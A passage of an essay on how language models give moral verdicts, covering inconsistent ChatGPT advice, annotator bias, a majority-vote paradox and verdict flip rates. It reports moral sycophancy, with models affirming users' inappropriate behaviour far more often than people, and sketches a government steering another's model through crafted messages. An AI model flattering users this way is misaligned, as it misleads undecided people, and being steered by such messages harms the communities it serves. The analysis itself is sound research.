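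People might follow moral advice even when it is inconsistent. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think*, researchers in Germany and Denmark found that ChatGPT sometimes generated arguments for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it, depending on how they worded the question. Its advice influenced people even when they knew it came from a machine.

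These experiments don't closely match moral sycophancy, because the persuasive chatbots led people towards a view, whereas a sycophantic model follows the user's. Its approval adds little harm if the user has already decided to act, but it matters more if the user was undecided and objected only to see whether the model would hold its position. Rabby and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues in which language models affirmed inappropriate behaviour in 42% of cases, much more often than people did. Users may therefore often receive such approval without arguing for it.

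### Whose standard makes a verdict wrong

The steps from verdict to harm depend on the verdict being wrong, and a mismatch with a label does not prove that it was. Park and colleagues state that their labels reflect English-speaking annotators in the United States and the United Kingdom "rather than universal moral correctness". Rabby and colleagues acknowledge that the sets they used are culturally and linguistically narrow. Readers from elsewhere may consider some of the listed failures correct, particularly in cases about loyalty, authority or sanctity.

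More annotators would not fully solve the problem. Snoswell and colleagues point out that combining reasonable people's judgements can produce an inconsistent result. For example, three annotators might agree that an act is wrong only if it hurt someone and was deliberate, but read the picture differently.

| Annotator | Did it hurt someone? | Was it deliberate? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | morally wrong |
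| Second | yes | no | not morally wrong |
| Third | no | yes | not morally wrong |
| Majority | yes | yes | not morally wrong |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each annotator's own answers are consistent. A model that used the majority's answers on both facts and applied the agreed rule would answer "morally wrong", and the test would count that as an error.

Snoswell and colleagues would judge models less on whether they match a label and more on whether they are reasonable. On their account, a reasonable model avoids clearly unacceptable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This standard suits the question of harm better because it separates approving a beating, which is a failure almost anywhere, from approving a breach of etiquette, which may not be. The open-weight models that Rabby and colleagues tested,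 like those in the study by Liu and colleagues, were steadier on harm (27% of verdicts changed) than on reciprocity (50%), so their most common failures were often not the most dangerous. The proprietary models, however, were least stable on care and harm, where about 12% and 11% of verdicts changed.

Snoswell and colleagues also want the users or communities that a model serves to be able to steer it within reasonable limits. Only 13 of the 69 papers they surveyed tested this. A flip rate can count such steering as a defect. If a model changes its verdict on a picture because a religious charity has explained its customs, the charity would consider that a good reason for the change.

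An institution could also use published failures to impose its own morality. For example, a government that wanted a model to condemn disrespect for officials could look in a catalogue of failures for what shifts verdicts about authority towards condemnation. The catalogue would help most when the government could only send ordinary messages to someone else's model, because if it had its own copy, it could retrain that instead.

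Published test cases could also help outsiders detect such an effort. If they could send the same pictures to the institution's service and to an unmodified copy of the model, they could compare the verdicts topic by topic. A large difference in the verdicts on authority would show that someone had changed how the service judged these cases. Neither that difference nor the labels from the United States and the United Kingdom would show whether the change served the community or only the people governing it.
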